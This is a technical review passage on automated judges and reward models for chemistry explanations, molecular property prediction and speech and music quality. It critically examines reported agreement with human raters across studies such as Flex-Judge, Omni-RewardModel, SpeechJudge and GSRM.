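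The judge agreed with the chemist in 77 of 108 verdicts (71%). Sun and colleagues treat the verdicts as independent and report a probability of about 1 in 90,000 that luck would produce agreement this high. But the verdicts cover only 18 molecules, with six verdicts on each (three in each order). If the judge tends to give the same verdict on a molecule all six times, the result is closer to matching the chemist on 13 of 18 molecules, and guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The judge also agreed in 50 of 66 verdicts (76%) on another 11 molecules, so it probably does better than chance.

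The order of the explanations also mattered. In the main set, the judge agreed with the chemist 81% of the time when the chemist's choice came second and 61% when it came first. A larger problem is that the test measures agreement about which explanation sounds better informed, and neither the chemist nor the judge had to verify that every claim was true.

*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, but the ratings were of exam questions instead of answers. Each question shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction and asks which feature explains an observed effect. GPT-5.2 and eight chemists rated 600 questions on four qualities, using a scale from 1 to 5. The agreement coefficient was 0.919 between GPT-5.2 and the chemists and 0.913 among the chemists.

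These figures are high partly because almost all the ratings were high. The chemists' average rating was 4.53, so a judge that gave every question a 5 would have had an average error of 0.47 points. GPT-5.2's average error was 0.55. It was at least as close as that trivial judge on three of the four qualities, but much worse on whether a question requires the drawing, with an average error of 0.79. That is worrying because the judge is supposed to keep out questions that can be answered from the text alone.

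Twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the questions, and the best got 78.6% right. Most of that model's mistakes came from choosing the wrong feature as the cause rather than misreading the drawing, and a judge of chemical explanations would also have to choose which feature is the cause.

How closely judges agree with people seems to depend heavily on the form of the answer. In *ChemOrch* (2025), a judge matched people on up to 99.75% of yes-or-no answers about molecular properties, but its scores for free-text answers correlated with theirs at 0.796. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found that on questions from outside its own dataset, a judge scored GPT-4o's answers more than one point higher on a five-point scale than people did.

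Chemists also disagree with one another about reasoning. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two researchers with chemistry training scored 60 records of models planning experiments. Their scores for the quality of the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.651. The judge's scores had correlations of 0.590 and 0.723 with theirs, so the judge agreed with the researchers on prediction quality about as much as they agreed with each other.

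### Letting a program compute the answer

For many claims about structure, nobody needs a judge. RDKit, a free chemistry program, can compute the answer. Suppose a model describes paracetamol as "a molecule with eight carbon atoms and one ring, in which the nitrogen and the hydroxyl group are on neighbouring ring carbons". A check would run as follows:

1. RDKit reads `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1` and builds a graph of 11 atoms and 11 bonds, not counting hydrogen.
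2. It counts the carbons and gets eight, so the first claim is true.
3. It finds one ring, so the second claim is true.
4. It finds that the shortest path from the nitrogen to the hydroxyl oxygen has five bonds. If they were on neighbouring ring carbons, the path would have three, so the third claim is false.

The program gives the same result every time, whichever valid SMILES string is used for the molecule. The weak point is turning the sentence into these checks. A language model that does this can misinterpret the sentence, but it no longer has to read the molecule.

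*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built this way, with 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. RDKit computes or checks every answer. Some questions ask for a count, such as the number of rings. Others ask which atoms belong to the feature, which is harder to guess correctly. The third kind asks for a new molecule that meets certain conditions, and the program accepts any molecule that does.

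The best of 38 open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120B at high reasoning effort, answered 47.5% of the questions correctly. It scored 46.8% on counting, 42.5% on identifying atoms and 53.7% on producing molecules. The small gap between the counting and identification scores suggests that when the model counted correctly, it had usually found the right atoms. Bartmann and colleagues didn't test closed models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models available.

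Many questions ask for up to five things at once, and an answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The best models did better on these than their accuracy on single questions would predict if errors were independent. The earlier estimate that a judge reads all five claims correctly 67% of the time may therefore be too low.

Models trained for chemistry did much worse than the best general ones. The highest score among them was 8.7%, and most scored lower than the general models they were built from. This was partly because they had become worse at following instructions about answer format. Training a specialised judge for molecules could cause the same problem.

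### What a program can't check

Programs have clear limits, which a few claims about paracetamol illustrate:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| It has eight carbon atoms | A program, exactly |
| It has two hydrogen-bond acceptors | A program, once someone picks a definition (a common rule that counts every nitrogen and oxygen gives three) |
| One conformer is more stable than another | A physics program, approximately |
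| It passes easily through an artificial membrane | A laboratory assay, or less reliably a model trained on assay results |
| It is a weaker acid than 4-nitrophenol because a nitro group draws electrons away more strongly | A measurement for the acidity, and a chemist or judge for the reason |

Some properties are easy to misclassify. RDKit calculates logP, which describes whether a compound dissolves more readily in oil than in water, by adding up a contribution from each atom. The sum is exact, but it only estimates what a laboratory would measure. A benchmark that uses this sum as the answer key tests whether a model can reproduce RDKit's estimate.

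Reference answers can't fully replace a judge for explanations either. In *Enhancing Multi-Step Chemical Mechanism Prediction with Graph-Guided Preference Data* (2026), GPT-5.2 graded proposed reaction mechanisms. In one case it rated both the model's mechanism and the reference as logical, but the chemists preferred the model's. Grading by similarity to the reference would have penalised the mechanism the chemists preferred.

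### Combining a program with a judge

*ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both a program and a judge model to check proposed routes for making a molecule. The program, RDKit, first rejects routes that it can't read or that don't produce the target. It also records any step in which the number of carbons or the size of a ring changes. The judge, Claude Opus 5, then receives these notes and passes or fails each step. If it fails one, the same model starts afresh and argues for the route as strongly as it can. The route passes if that defence succeeds.

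One failed route shows why the notes help. The starting materials for a step contained 19 carbon atoms that should all have ended up in the product, but the product had only 18. A judge could easily miss this in a long string, but a program can't miscount. In other failed routes, the atoms added up but no known mechanism could produce the change, which takes chemical knowledge to spot. Of 497 failed routes planned by GPT-5.6 Sol, 23% had carbons that appeared or vanished without explanation, and 33% had a change with no known mechanism. Most of the rest had a product with the wrong connections.

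A researcher trained in synthetic chemistry agreed with the combined check on 57 of 59 routes (kappa 0.93) and 267 of 274 steps (kappa 0.89). This is the highest agreement with a chemist in any of these studies of free-form chemical reasoning. However, the reviewer could see the automatic verdicts and the reasons for them, which probably raised the agreement, and the routes covered only six target molecules. Xie and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for blind reviews by several chemists.

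In a harder test, chemists used ReTRACE's proposals to make two new compounds in the laboratory, but they had to revise both routes first. In one route, an unprotected acid group could have taken part in an unwanted reaction, and a late step would probably have given a poor yield.

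## Training a judge on text alone

Labels for sounds, 3D objects and molecules are scarce, but labels for written answers are plentiful. If a model could learn to judge from text and apply that skill to other kinds of data, developers could do without many of the missing labels. Ko and colleagues tested this idea with Flex-Judge, a family of judges trained on 1,000 written examples.

### Why the skill might carry over

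The idea comes from multilingual language models. Fine-tuning such a model on a task in one language often improves its performance on the same task in other languages, provided the model represents the languages in a shared way. Ko and colleagues hypothesise that the same holds across modalities, so if a model represents text, sound and images in one shared space, training it to judge text should also help it judge sound and images.

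Text examples can't teach everything a judge needs. Before skill at judging can help a judge mark down a robotic voice, its encoder must preserve whatever makes the voice robotic, and its language model must be able to interpret that information. The hypothesis therefore predicts large gains where a model already perceives a fault but judges it badly, and small gains elsewhere. DeSTA2.5-Audio might benefit, because it labelled 70% of emotions correctly but only guessed when choosing a reply.

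### Choosing the 1,000 examples

Ko and colleagues built their training set as follows:

1. They took questions with two written answers each from JudgeLM-100K, a collection of 100,000 examples that GPT-4o had already scored.
2. JudgeLRM-7B, a text judge that reasons before it scores, wrote an assessment of each pair.
3. They discarded every assessment whose scores didn't match GPT-4o's, which left about 20,000.
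4. For pairwise judging, they kept the 500 longest assessments, all over 750 tokens (pieces of words).
5. For pointwise judging, they took 500 assessments with long reasoning about the first answer and cut the part about the second.
6. They converted a random share of the scores from a ten-point to a five-point scale, so that the judge would learn to follow different instructions.

The labels are therefore verdicts that two models agreed on, with no new human ratings. Filtering by agreement with GPT-4o produced a better judge than picking examples at random. Favouring long assessments, which the researchers take as a sign of difficult questions, also beat random selection.

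Fine-tuning the language-model part of two open models produced the new judges. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images and video, became Flex-VL-7B, and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also accepts audio, became Flex-Omni-7B. Each run took about an hour and a half on two graphics processors. On text, the new judges were about as good as their teacher, JudgeLRM-7B. In one test, Flex-Omni-7B agreed with human verdicts on 76.2% of pairs and JudgeLRM-7B on 76.4%.

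Training on more text made the judges better at evaluating text but worse at evaluating images. Ko and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. The encoder still produces the same vectors, but the language model that interprets them has changed. A small training set limits the damage. Using assessments from JudgeLRM-7B also helps because it has the same underlying language model as the two Flex judges. Its assessments resemble what the Flex judges would have written, so learning from them requires smaller changes.

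Flex-VL-7B kept its general ability to understand images after the training. Its accuracy went from 80.8% to 80.3% on questions about text in images, and from 67.5% to 72.1% on questions that combine a picture with outside knowledge. The paper reports no such check for audio.

### Reasoning before the verdict

To find out whether reasoning matters, Ko and colleagues trained a second version of each judge on the same examples with the order reversed, so that the verdict came first and the reasoning followed. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after a verdict can't influence it. These are results on two collections of image tasks, MLLM-as-a-Judge and VL-RewardBench:

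| Model and test | Before training | Verdict first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex-VL, correlation of scores with people's | 0.165 | 0.290 | 0.332 |
| Flex-VL, pairs with ties (%) | 42.3 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Flex-VL, VL-RewardBench (%) | 36.3 | 39.3 | 48.6 |
| Flex-Omni, correlation of scores with people's | 0.072 | 0.224 | 0.306 |
| Flex-Omni, pairs with ties (%) | 47.1 | 48.6 | 53.2 |
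| Flex-Omni, VL-RewardBench (%) | 23.5 | 39.9 | 48.0 |

Reasoning before the verdict was better every time, but in four of the six rows, putting the verdict first still gave most of the improvement over the original model. Some of what the judges learned may be simple, such as giving a clear verdict in the requested form. Qwen2.5-Omni's 23.5% on VL-RewardBench supports this. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the model probably often failed to return a usable verdict, for example by giving both answers the same score.

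The researchers also trained a version of Flex-VL on 1,000 image examples, and it did worse than the text-trained version on every test. They conclude that data quality matters more than modality. The comparison can't establish that, or rule out that good image labels would beat good text labels, because the image examples came from Flex-VL's own verdicts and lacked the check against GPT-4o. The image-trained version also got only 19.8% of pairs right when ties were allowed, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so something more basic than its judgment had probably gone wrong.

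### Results on sound

For audio, Flex-Omni-7B rated recordings from four public collections. NISQA has speech with the kinds of damage that phone and internet calls cause, while BVCC and SOMOS have synthetic voices. In VoxSim, the task is to rate how similar two speakers sound. The table gives Pearson correlations with average human ratings for single recordings, or for single pairs in VoxSim:

| Judge | NISQA | BVCC | SOMOS | VoxSim |
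|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, before training | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.074 | 0.211 |
| Flex-Omni-7B | 0.545 | 0.081 | 0.150 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.408 | 0.044 | 0.119 | 0.451 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.567 | 0.261 | 0.193 | 0.661 |
| Qwen2-Audio, trained on human ratings | 0.768 | 0.681 | 0.583 | 0.415 |
| Best specialised predictor | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.687 | 0.835 |

Ko and colleagues' claim that Flex-Omni-7B outperforms even Gemini 2.0 Flash is true on the three collections about quality, but Flex-Omni-7B is far behind on speaker similarity. Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than Flex-Omni-7B on all four collections.

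On NISQA, text training closed about half the gap between the original model and the best specialised predictor. On the other three collections, it closed between 3% and 12%. On BVCC, it raised the correlation from 0.056 to 0.081, but the test set has 742 recordings, so 0.081 is barely distinguishable from zero and the improvement could easily be due to chance. Averaging over all the recordings from each synthesiser raises the correlation only to 0.144, compared with 0.939 for the specialised predictor.

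This pattern fits the idea that text training helps a model use what it can already detect. Noise and dropouts are probably easier to detect than a slightly unnatural synthetic voice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was also much better on NISQA than on BVCC or SOMOS. Flex-Omni-7B could learn from text that noisy speech deserves a low score, but not what makes one synthetic voice sound more human than another.

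Flex-Omni-7B also took the test by Pu and colleagues. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched people's, with ties allowed:

| Output graded | Before training | Flex-Omni-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about a sound | 51.5 | 67.0 | 69.5 |
| Sound made from text | 39.5 | 40.5 | 26.0 |
| Sound made from an image | 32.5 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| Sound made from a video | 35.5 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
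| Edited sound | 40.5 | 38.0 | 57.5 |

Judging from the published scores, each task probably had about 200 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Text training clearly helped the model judge text about sounds, the task closest to the training examples. It made no measurable difference in judging edited sounds or sounds made from text, but the score on sounds made from images rose 40 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also did well on that task, so most of its pairs probably had an obvious winner that the original model failed to name. The reason for that failure can't be determined from the published scores.

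### A judge for molecules

No public labels exist for testing a judge of molecular explanations in the same way, so Ko and colleagues tested theirs indirectly, by using it to improve another model. They started from Mol-LLaMA, which consists of Llama 3.1 8B, molecular encoders, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that prepare the language model for molecules. They fine-tuned only the Llama part on the 1,000 text examples and then reattached everything else. The weights of the resulting judge, Flex-Mol-LLaMA, are in effect a sum:

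W = W₀ + Δ(molecules) + Δ(judging)

W₀ is the original Llama model, and the two Δs are changes learned separately. Nothing guarantees that they work together, although small changes are less likely to interfere. JudgeLRM-7B isn't built on Llama, so one of the earlier safeguards is missing here.

The task was to predict membrane permeability, as in the tests by Kim and colleagues. For best-of-16 selection, Flex-Mol-LLaMA scored 16 of Mol-LLaMA's answers, each with an explanation. In preference training, Flex-Mol-LLaMA chose between pairs of Mol-LLaMA's answers to other questions about molecules, and the researchers trained Mol-LLaMA on 4,253 of these choices. These are the percentages of correct predictions with three prompts:

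| Method | Plain prompt | Step by step | With hints about relevant properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mol-LLaMA | 63.55 | 64.37 | 72.48 |
| Best of 16 | 68.85 | 69.83 | 77.49 |
| Preference training | 76.41 | 75.92 | 80.10 |

Both methods improved accuracy with every prompt, and answers the judge scored higher were more often correct. Ko and colleagues conclude that the judge's signals are reliable and that the 80.10% exceeds the previous state of the art.

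### What the permeability result is worth

A model can score higher than all nine results above by giving every molecule the same label. Kim and colleagues found that two older models did this in what appears to be the same test and scored 84.52%, because that label is correct for most of the molecules. A Llama 2 version of LLaMo that used both labels also beat 80.10%, scoring 84.28% by giving the less common label only about three times.

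Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is this common. The documentation for *load_pampa_ncats*, a function in the chemistry software library scikit-fingerprints, lists 2,034 molecules in the full dataset and recommends AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random molecule from one class above a random molecule from the other. A model that gives every molecule the same answer scores only 0.5.

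The published figures show how misleading accuracy can be here. Kim and colleagues report how often each model gave each label, and their percentages fit a test set of 407 molecules, 63 of which have the less common label. From these numbers one can work out how often Mol-LLaMA gave that label rightly and wrongly:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Gave the less common label to the 63 that have it | Gave it to the 344 that don't |
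|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.55 | 32 (51%) | 118 (34%) |
| Step by step | 64.37 | 24 (38%) | 106 (31%) |
| With hints | 72.48 | 11 (17%) | 60 (17%) |

Mol-LLaMA's predictions contained some information about the molecules with the plain prompt but none with the hints, because when given hints it assigned the less common label equally often to molecules in both classes. Its accuracy was still nine points higher with the hints because it assigned the common label more often.

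The gains from Flex-Mol-LLaMA could have the same cause. If a model ignores the molecule and gives the common label with probability q, its expected accuracy is

0.845q + 0.155(1 − q)

At q = 0.94 this comes to about 80%, the best result after preference training. The judge's scores would also correlate with accuracy if the judge merely preferred explanations that end in the common label. The gains may be real, but accuracy alone can't establish that, and Ko and colleagues don't report how often their improved models gave each label.

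Ko and colleagues also don't compare the best-of-16 result with a simple vote, which takes the most frequent of the 16 answers and needs no judge. Suppose Mol-LLaMA, given the hints, chose the common label 83% of the time for every molecule, with independent answers. A vote among 16 answers would then almost always produce the common label and score about 84%, well above the 77.49% with the judge. Real answers about one molecule are unlikely to be so independent, but a vote might still do as well as the judge.

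Preference training has a similar gap. Mol-LLaMA answered each question twice, once at a sampling temperature of 0.8 and once at 1.2, which makes the wording more random. The researchers kept a pair only if the judge, Flex-Mol-LLaMA, preferred the 0.8 answer whichever answer came first. The judge therefore decided which pairs to keep, but the 0.8 answer was the preferred one in all of them. Training on every pair, with the 0.8 answer always preferred, would show how much the judge added.

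One published example raises doubts about the judge's accuracy in chemistry. The molecule consists of two linked amino acids, one modified, with a single naphthalene group attached. Mol-LLaMA's first answer identified it as N-acetylfentanyl, a synthetic opioid. The second called it a derivative of the amino acid lysine with two naphthyl groups. The second answer is wrong in its details but much closer, since fentanyl and its relatives contain a piperidine ring that this molecule lacks. The judge, Flex-Mol-LLaMA, gave the first answer 9 and the second 4. It treated the opioid identification as correct and marked the second answer down for not describing an opioid.

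A single example can't show how often this happens, and Ko and colleagues didn't compare the judge's verdicts with those of chemists. Even a large, real gain in predicting permeability wouldn't make up for the lack of that comparison, because the explanations could still be wrong. They also don't report running the judge without the encoded molecule.

### Thermal images and point clouds

Ko and colleagues didn't test Flex-Judge on thermal images.

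The researchers tried to build a judge for point clouds and failed. They started from 3D-LLM, whose language model, Flan-T5-XL, can process only 512 tokens at a time. The pairwise training examples wouldn't fit, because each has over 750 tokens of reasoning. The researchers also blame the model's weak reasoning. Because the language model was unsuitable, this failure is little evidence about whether judging skill can carry over to 3D shapes. Newer point-cloud models, such as those that Iskandar and colleagues built on Qwen3.5, would allow a fairer test.

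### A larger test with Omni-RewardModel

Jin and colleagues trained a judge, Omni-RewardModel, on 317,000 preference pairs. About 74,000 are pairs of written answers, 161,000 pairs of texts about images, 70,000 pairs of generated images and 12,000 pairs of generated videos. None contains audio or 3D objects, so any improvement in judging them must transfer from text, images and video.

The version that accepts audio is built on MiniCPM-o 2.6, an open model. The researchers froze its image and audio encoders and trained the language model, with a small added part that outputs a score. It writes no reasoning. For each pair, training reduces the loss

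L = −log [ e^a / (e^a + e^b) ]

where a is the score of the preferred output and b the score of the other. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is small. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is large.

Jin and colleagues also trained separate versions on parts of the collection to see which data mattered. The most striking result was for generated sound, where training on written answers alone raised accuracy from 21.90% to 55.96% with ties included. This looks like strong transfer from text to sound.

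Most of that gain comes from how the two models handle ties. The original MiniCPM-o 2.6 could answer "tie", and it got 90 of the 411 pairs right. When it had to choose a winner on the 396 pairs that people hadn't called ties, it got 217 right, so it had evidently been calling ties far too often. The trained model instead gives each clip a score, and the researchers count a tie when the two scores differ by less than a threshold, which they set to give the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself. Because there are so few real ties, the best threshold is close to zero, and the trained model got about 230 pairs right whether or not the test included ties.

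A fair comparison is 217 against 230 out of 396 (54.8% against 58.1%). This reduces the 34-point gain to 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error.

These are the results without ties for all the versions:

| Training data | Written answers | Text about a sound | Sound | Image | Video | 3D object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.0 | 69.8 | 54.8 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 54.9 |
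| Written answers | 85.2 | 74.6 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 56.1 |
| Text about images | 85.8 | 74.3 | 63.6 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Images and videos | 59.8 | 63.5 | 58.8 | 67.8 | 73.6 | 77.3 |
| Everything | 85.8 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 77.7 |

Training on written answers alone cut accuracy on images and videos to about the level of guessing. This fits the finding that too much text harms perception, since this version learned from about 74 times as many examples as Flex-Judge. Training on images and videos similarly hurt accuracy on written answers. Even within a single model, skill at judging one kind of output doesn't automatically carry over to another.

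The large gain on 3D objects is weak evidence of transfer, because the benchmark shows the objects as pictures and nearly all the improvement came from training on images and videos.

Sound is the better test, because the training data contains nothing like it. Training on all the data raised accuracy on sound by 11.6 points to 66.4%, higher than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the same pairs. This is the best evidence in either study that a judge can improve at grading a signal it had no training examples of. The gain came from training on a mixture of modalities, not text alone, and didn't require written reasoning.

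The gain is less certain than it would be with 396 independent labels, because these cover only about 137 different pairs of clips. If labels for the same pair tend to be right or wrong together, the margin of error on each score is closer to 8 points than 5. Still, a developer with no audio labels has some reason to add preference data from images and videos instead of more text.

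## Public preference data for speech and music, and judges trained on it

Developers of judges for speech and music no longer have to manage without audio labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechJudge*, collected listeners' verdicts on 99,000 pairs of synthetic speech clips. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had people label 4,027 pairs of music clips and a model label another 110,000. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, trained a music judge on four public datasets from 2025. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDiaReward*, built pairs of spoken dialogues in a way that fixes which one counts as better. The last column shows what the papers announce as available:

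| Resource | Year | Size | Label | Languages or genres | Licence | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-Data | 2025 | 99,000 pairs | Listeners choose the more natural clip | Chinese, English, both mixed | – | Data, weights, code |
| SDiaReward-Dataset | 2026 | 13,356 pairs | Real speech beats synthetic, spoken style beats written | Conversations from YouTube, acted and studio dialogue | Non-commercial research | Code, labels and metadata, no original audio |
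| CMI-Pref | 2026 | 4,027 pairs | Annotators choose on musicality and on fit to the prompt | Songs and instrumental music | CC BY-NC-SA | Data, weights, code |
| CMI-Pref-Pseudo | 2026 | 110,000 pairs | Qwen3-Omni chooses on the same two qualities | Songs and instrumental music | CC BY-NC-SA | Data |
| AIME | 2025 | 15,600 pairs | Crowdworkers choose the better clip | Music made from text | – | Data |
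| Music Arena | 2025 | 2,800 votes | Website users choose the better clip | Music made from text | CC BY or non-commercial | Data |
| MusicPrefs | 2025 | About 2,500 pairs | Crowdworkers choose the better clip | Music made from text | – | Data |
| SongEval | 2025 | 2,399 songs | Professional musicians rate five qualities | Full songs | – | Data |
| TuneJury | 2026 | 17,554 training pairs from the four sets above | No new labels | Instrumental music | – | Weights, code |

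Where the licence column has a dash, users will need to look up the terms on the dataset's own page. They will also need to check that the files are online, because some papers only say that they "will release" them. Other researchers have evidently obtained the SpeechJudge weights, since Lu and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues both tested the model. Some of the music in CMI-Pref comes from commercial services such as Suno, and Ma and colleagues publish only what those services' terms allow.

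Older public collections such as NISQA, BVCC and SOMOS, which were used to test Flex-Judge, contain ratings of single recordings. Zhang and colleagues point out that such collections are small and often lack speech from advanced synthesisers. In their test, UTMOS, a predictor trained on such ratings, picked the more natural of two modern clips only 53.7% of the time.

Other papers describe judges that outsiders can't necessarily use. *M5-TTS* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal judge called VoiceJudge, trained on about 100,000 human preference pairs. According to VoiceJudge, the team's speech synthesiser sounded more natural than a rival in 84.9% of comparisons, or 86.5% with the order reversed. Other researchers can't check those figures until the team releases the weights, as it plans to. *SpeechLLM-as-Judges* (2026) describes a speech-quality judge trained for several languages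 and also promises a release.

### What 42,000 labelled pairs add

Zhang and colleagues made their clips with six speech synthesisers. Two trained annotators compared each pair, and a third joined when they disagreed. The project took 69 annotators two months and would cost about $70,000 at market rates, or roughly 70 cents a pair.

Fewer than half of the pairs were suitable for training. Removing ties and pairs without a majority left 79,000. In many of these, one clip was much harder to understand, and annotators tended to prefer the clearer one even if it sounded less natural. Removing those pairs left 44,000, which cost about $1.60 each. The researchers set aside 1,000 pairs for the final test and 1,000 for development, and trained on the other 42,000.

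They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. One outputs a score for each clip, and the other explains its reasoning before it judges. To train the second version, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write an explanation and a verdict for each pair. Qwen first learned to imitate the explanations whose verdicts matched the listeners'. Then, on the pairs that Gemini got wrong, Qwen wrote its own reasoning and received a reward of 1 for choosing the clip listeners preferred and −1 for choosing the other.

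| Judge | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 67.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.1 |
| Qwen, trained to output a score | 72.7 |
| Qwen, trained on Gemini's explanations | 75.3 |
| Qwen, with reinforcement learning added | 77.2 |
| The same, majority of ten verdicts | 79.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the listeners' labels, which raised Qwen's accuracy by 12 points without any written reasoning. The two reasoning stages added another 4.5 points. The 1.9 points from reinforcement learning could be due to chance, because the test has only 1,000 pairs.

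These pairs are also easy, because the test includes only those on which every annotator preferred the same clip. In the full dataset, annotators agreed completely on 51.5% of pairs, including those they all called a tie. Accuracy on typical pairs would probably be lower.

The trained judge's skill is also narrow. When Lu and colleagues tested it on real conversations paired with synthetic versions of the same words, it preferred the real one 54.4% of the time. Its training data contained no ties, which may be why it rarely recognised ties in the tests by Jeon and colleagues.

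Zhang and colleagues also used the judge to train a new synthesiser. Listeners rated the result 0.25 points (±0.09) more natural than the original. Training without the judge, on an existing intelligibility dataset, gave a gain of 0.18 (±0.07), so it's unclear how much the judge added.

### Judging an unfamiliar speech system

Developers need judges that work on synthesisers newer than the training data. *GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Meta's in-house systems. It trained a judge on about 31,000 ratings of 4,579 synthetic dialogues, each roughly 50 seconds long, and tested it on 1,000 more dialogues from the same system and 490 from a different one.

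To create the training examples, software measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel. GPT-4o turned the measurements and the transcript into notes on what sounded right or wrong, then wrote an explanation linking the notes to the human ratings. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B learned to produce the notes, the explanation and the scores from the recording alone. These are Pearson correlations with the average human rating of how human the speech sounded:

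| Judge | Same system | Different system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given recordings | −0.05 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the measurements as text | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Audio-quality model trained on the same ratings | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| GSRM | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The simpler trained model did almost as well as GSRM on the familiar system, but GSRM's correlation was about twice as high on the unfamiliar one. Removing the pitch measurements from the training examples lowered GSRM's correlation on the unfamiliar system by more than 0.12.

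Shen and colleagues say that 0.465, the unrounded figure for the different system, approaches human consistency. Their benchmark is 0.532, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the panel, which they treat as an upper limit. But they compared GSRM with the whole panel's average, which is less noisy than half a panel's. If two halves correlate at r, the reliability of the whole panel is

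2r / (1 + r)

This comes to 0.69, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about √0.69 = 0.83. Compared with half a panel, GSRM would score about 0.465 × √(0.532/0.69) = 0.41. The fair comparison is therefore 0.41 against 0.53, which still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

More ratings would probably help. The researchers trained versions on 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,579 dialogues, and the correlation on the unfamiliar system rose steadily with the number of dialogues.

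Even a judge with a moderate correlation can provide a useful training signal. After Meta's voice model was trained on GSRM's scores, listeners found the new version more natural in 82% of comparisons and the old one in 12%. The reward also included scores for what the model said, so the gain may not come from the voice ratings alone.

### Stretching 315 labelled comparisons

*SpeechCritic* describes a way to train a judge with far fewer human labels. The task resembles choosing a dubbed voice. Given an English recording and two Japanese versions, the judge picks the better version overall and compares them on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio artifacts. Japanese listeners labelled 315 comparisons for development and 290 for testing, with at least three people on each. The researchers then proceeded as follows:

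1. They computed 14 candidate measures, such as how far each version's length differs from the original's.
2. They kept a measure only if it helped predict listeners' verdicts on comparisons held out from the fitting.
3. They converted each remaining measure into probabilities. If version A's length is much closer to the original, for example, the result for timing might be 60% for A, 30% for a tie and 10% for B.
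4. Gemini 3.1 Pro received the recordings with these probabilities as hints, which it could overrule, and labelled 11,824 new comparisons.
5. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B learned from Gemini's verdicts and explanations.

The measures kept were speaker similarity, emotional intensity, a combination of length and loudness pattern, and errors in an automatic transcript. Several equally plausible measures failed in small listening studies with linguists. One measure of emotional similarity was unreliable on Japanese speech, and matching the pitch curve or the pauses added nothing to the simpler measures. A NISQA model for synthetic speech did worse than chance at judging artifacts. No measure of artifacts passed, so Gemini received no hint about them. The studies were only a rough screen, with about 30 pairs each, but they show why a plausible acoustic measure needs checking against listeners.

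The hints mainly corrected Gemini's tendency to call too few ties. Listeners called 55% of the comparisons on single qualities a tie, while Gemini without hints called only 20%. With hints, its agreement with listeners on the five qualities rose from 42.3% to 48.5%, measured by an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts. Its accuracy on the overall choice didn't change detectably (71.3% without hints and 69.9% with them).

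The best version of the small judge chose the listeners' overall favourite 73.9% of the time, about as often as the much larger Gemini. It was right on 85.9% of comparisons where all three listeners agreed and 56.9% where they split two to one. Before training, Qwen scored 13.1%, mostly because it called ties when the task required a winner.

Adding more machine labels eventually made the judge worse. A judge trained on 80% of the 9,797 labels left after filtering did better than one trained on all of them. The researchers suggest that the extra labels added errors as well as variety.

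The training code is public, but the trained judges are not.

### Dialogue labels without listeners

Lu and colleagues avoided most of the cost of human labels by deciding in advance which half of each pair was better. In 10,856 pairs, a recording of people talking competes with a synthetic version of the same words. In the other 2,500, one synthesiser voices both a formally written dialogue and a rewrite with fillers and unfinished sentences, and the rewrite counts as better. These are the percentages of pairs on which each judge chose the intended winner:

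| Judge | Real or synthetic speech | Spoken or written style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1 | 98.0 |
| SpeechJudge | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 98.8 |
| SDiaReward-7B | 96.6 | 97.2 |

GPT-4o Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always recognised the spoken style, which can be identified from the words. When the words were the same, GPT-4o Audio's accuracy was close to chance.

The judge's 96.6% agreement with the labels is weak evidence that it predicts what listeners prefer. In a check of 20 random pairs, annotators agreed with the intended winner only 76.7% of the time. Because the judge follows the labels much more closely than people do, it has probably learned to recognise real recordings. It chose the real recording in every pair from YouTube, which suggests that it may have used a shortcut such as background noise.

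Lu and colleagues argue that the judge responds to expressive speech and not just to artifacts. When tested on synthetic speech from three systems it hadn't trained on, the judge still chose the real recording 91% to 98% of the time. This shows that it didn't depend on the flaws of one synthesiser, but it may still have relied on a cue in the real recordings that is unrelated to expressiveness.

Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *ParaS2S*, addressed a different problem, judges that guess a speaker's tone from the words. A user might say "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" happily or angrily, and each tone calls for a different reply. The researchers found that audio models often invented a tone that suited the words, so they split the work into separate steps:

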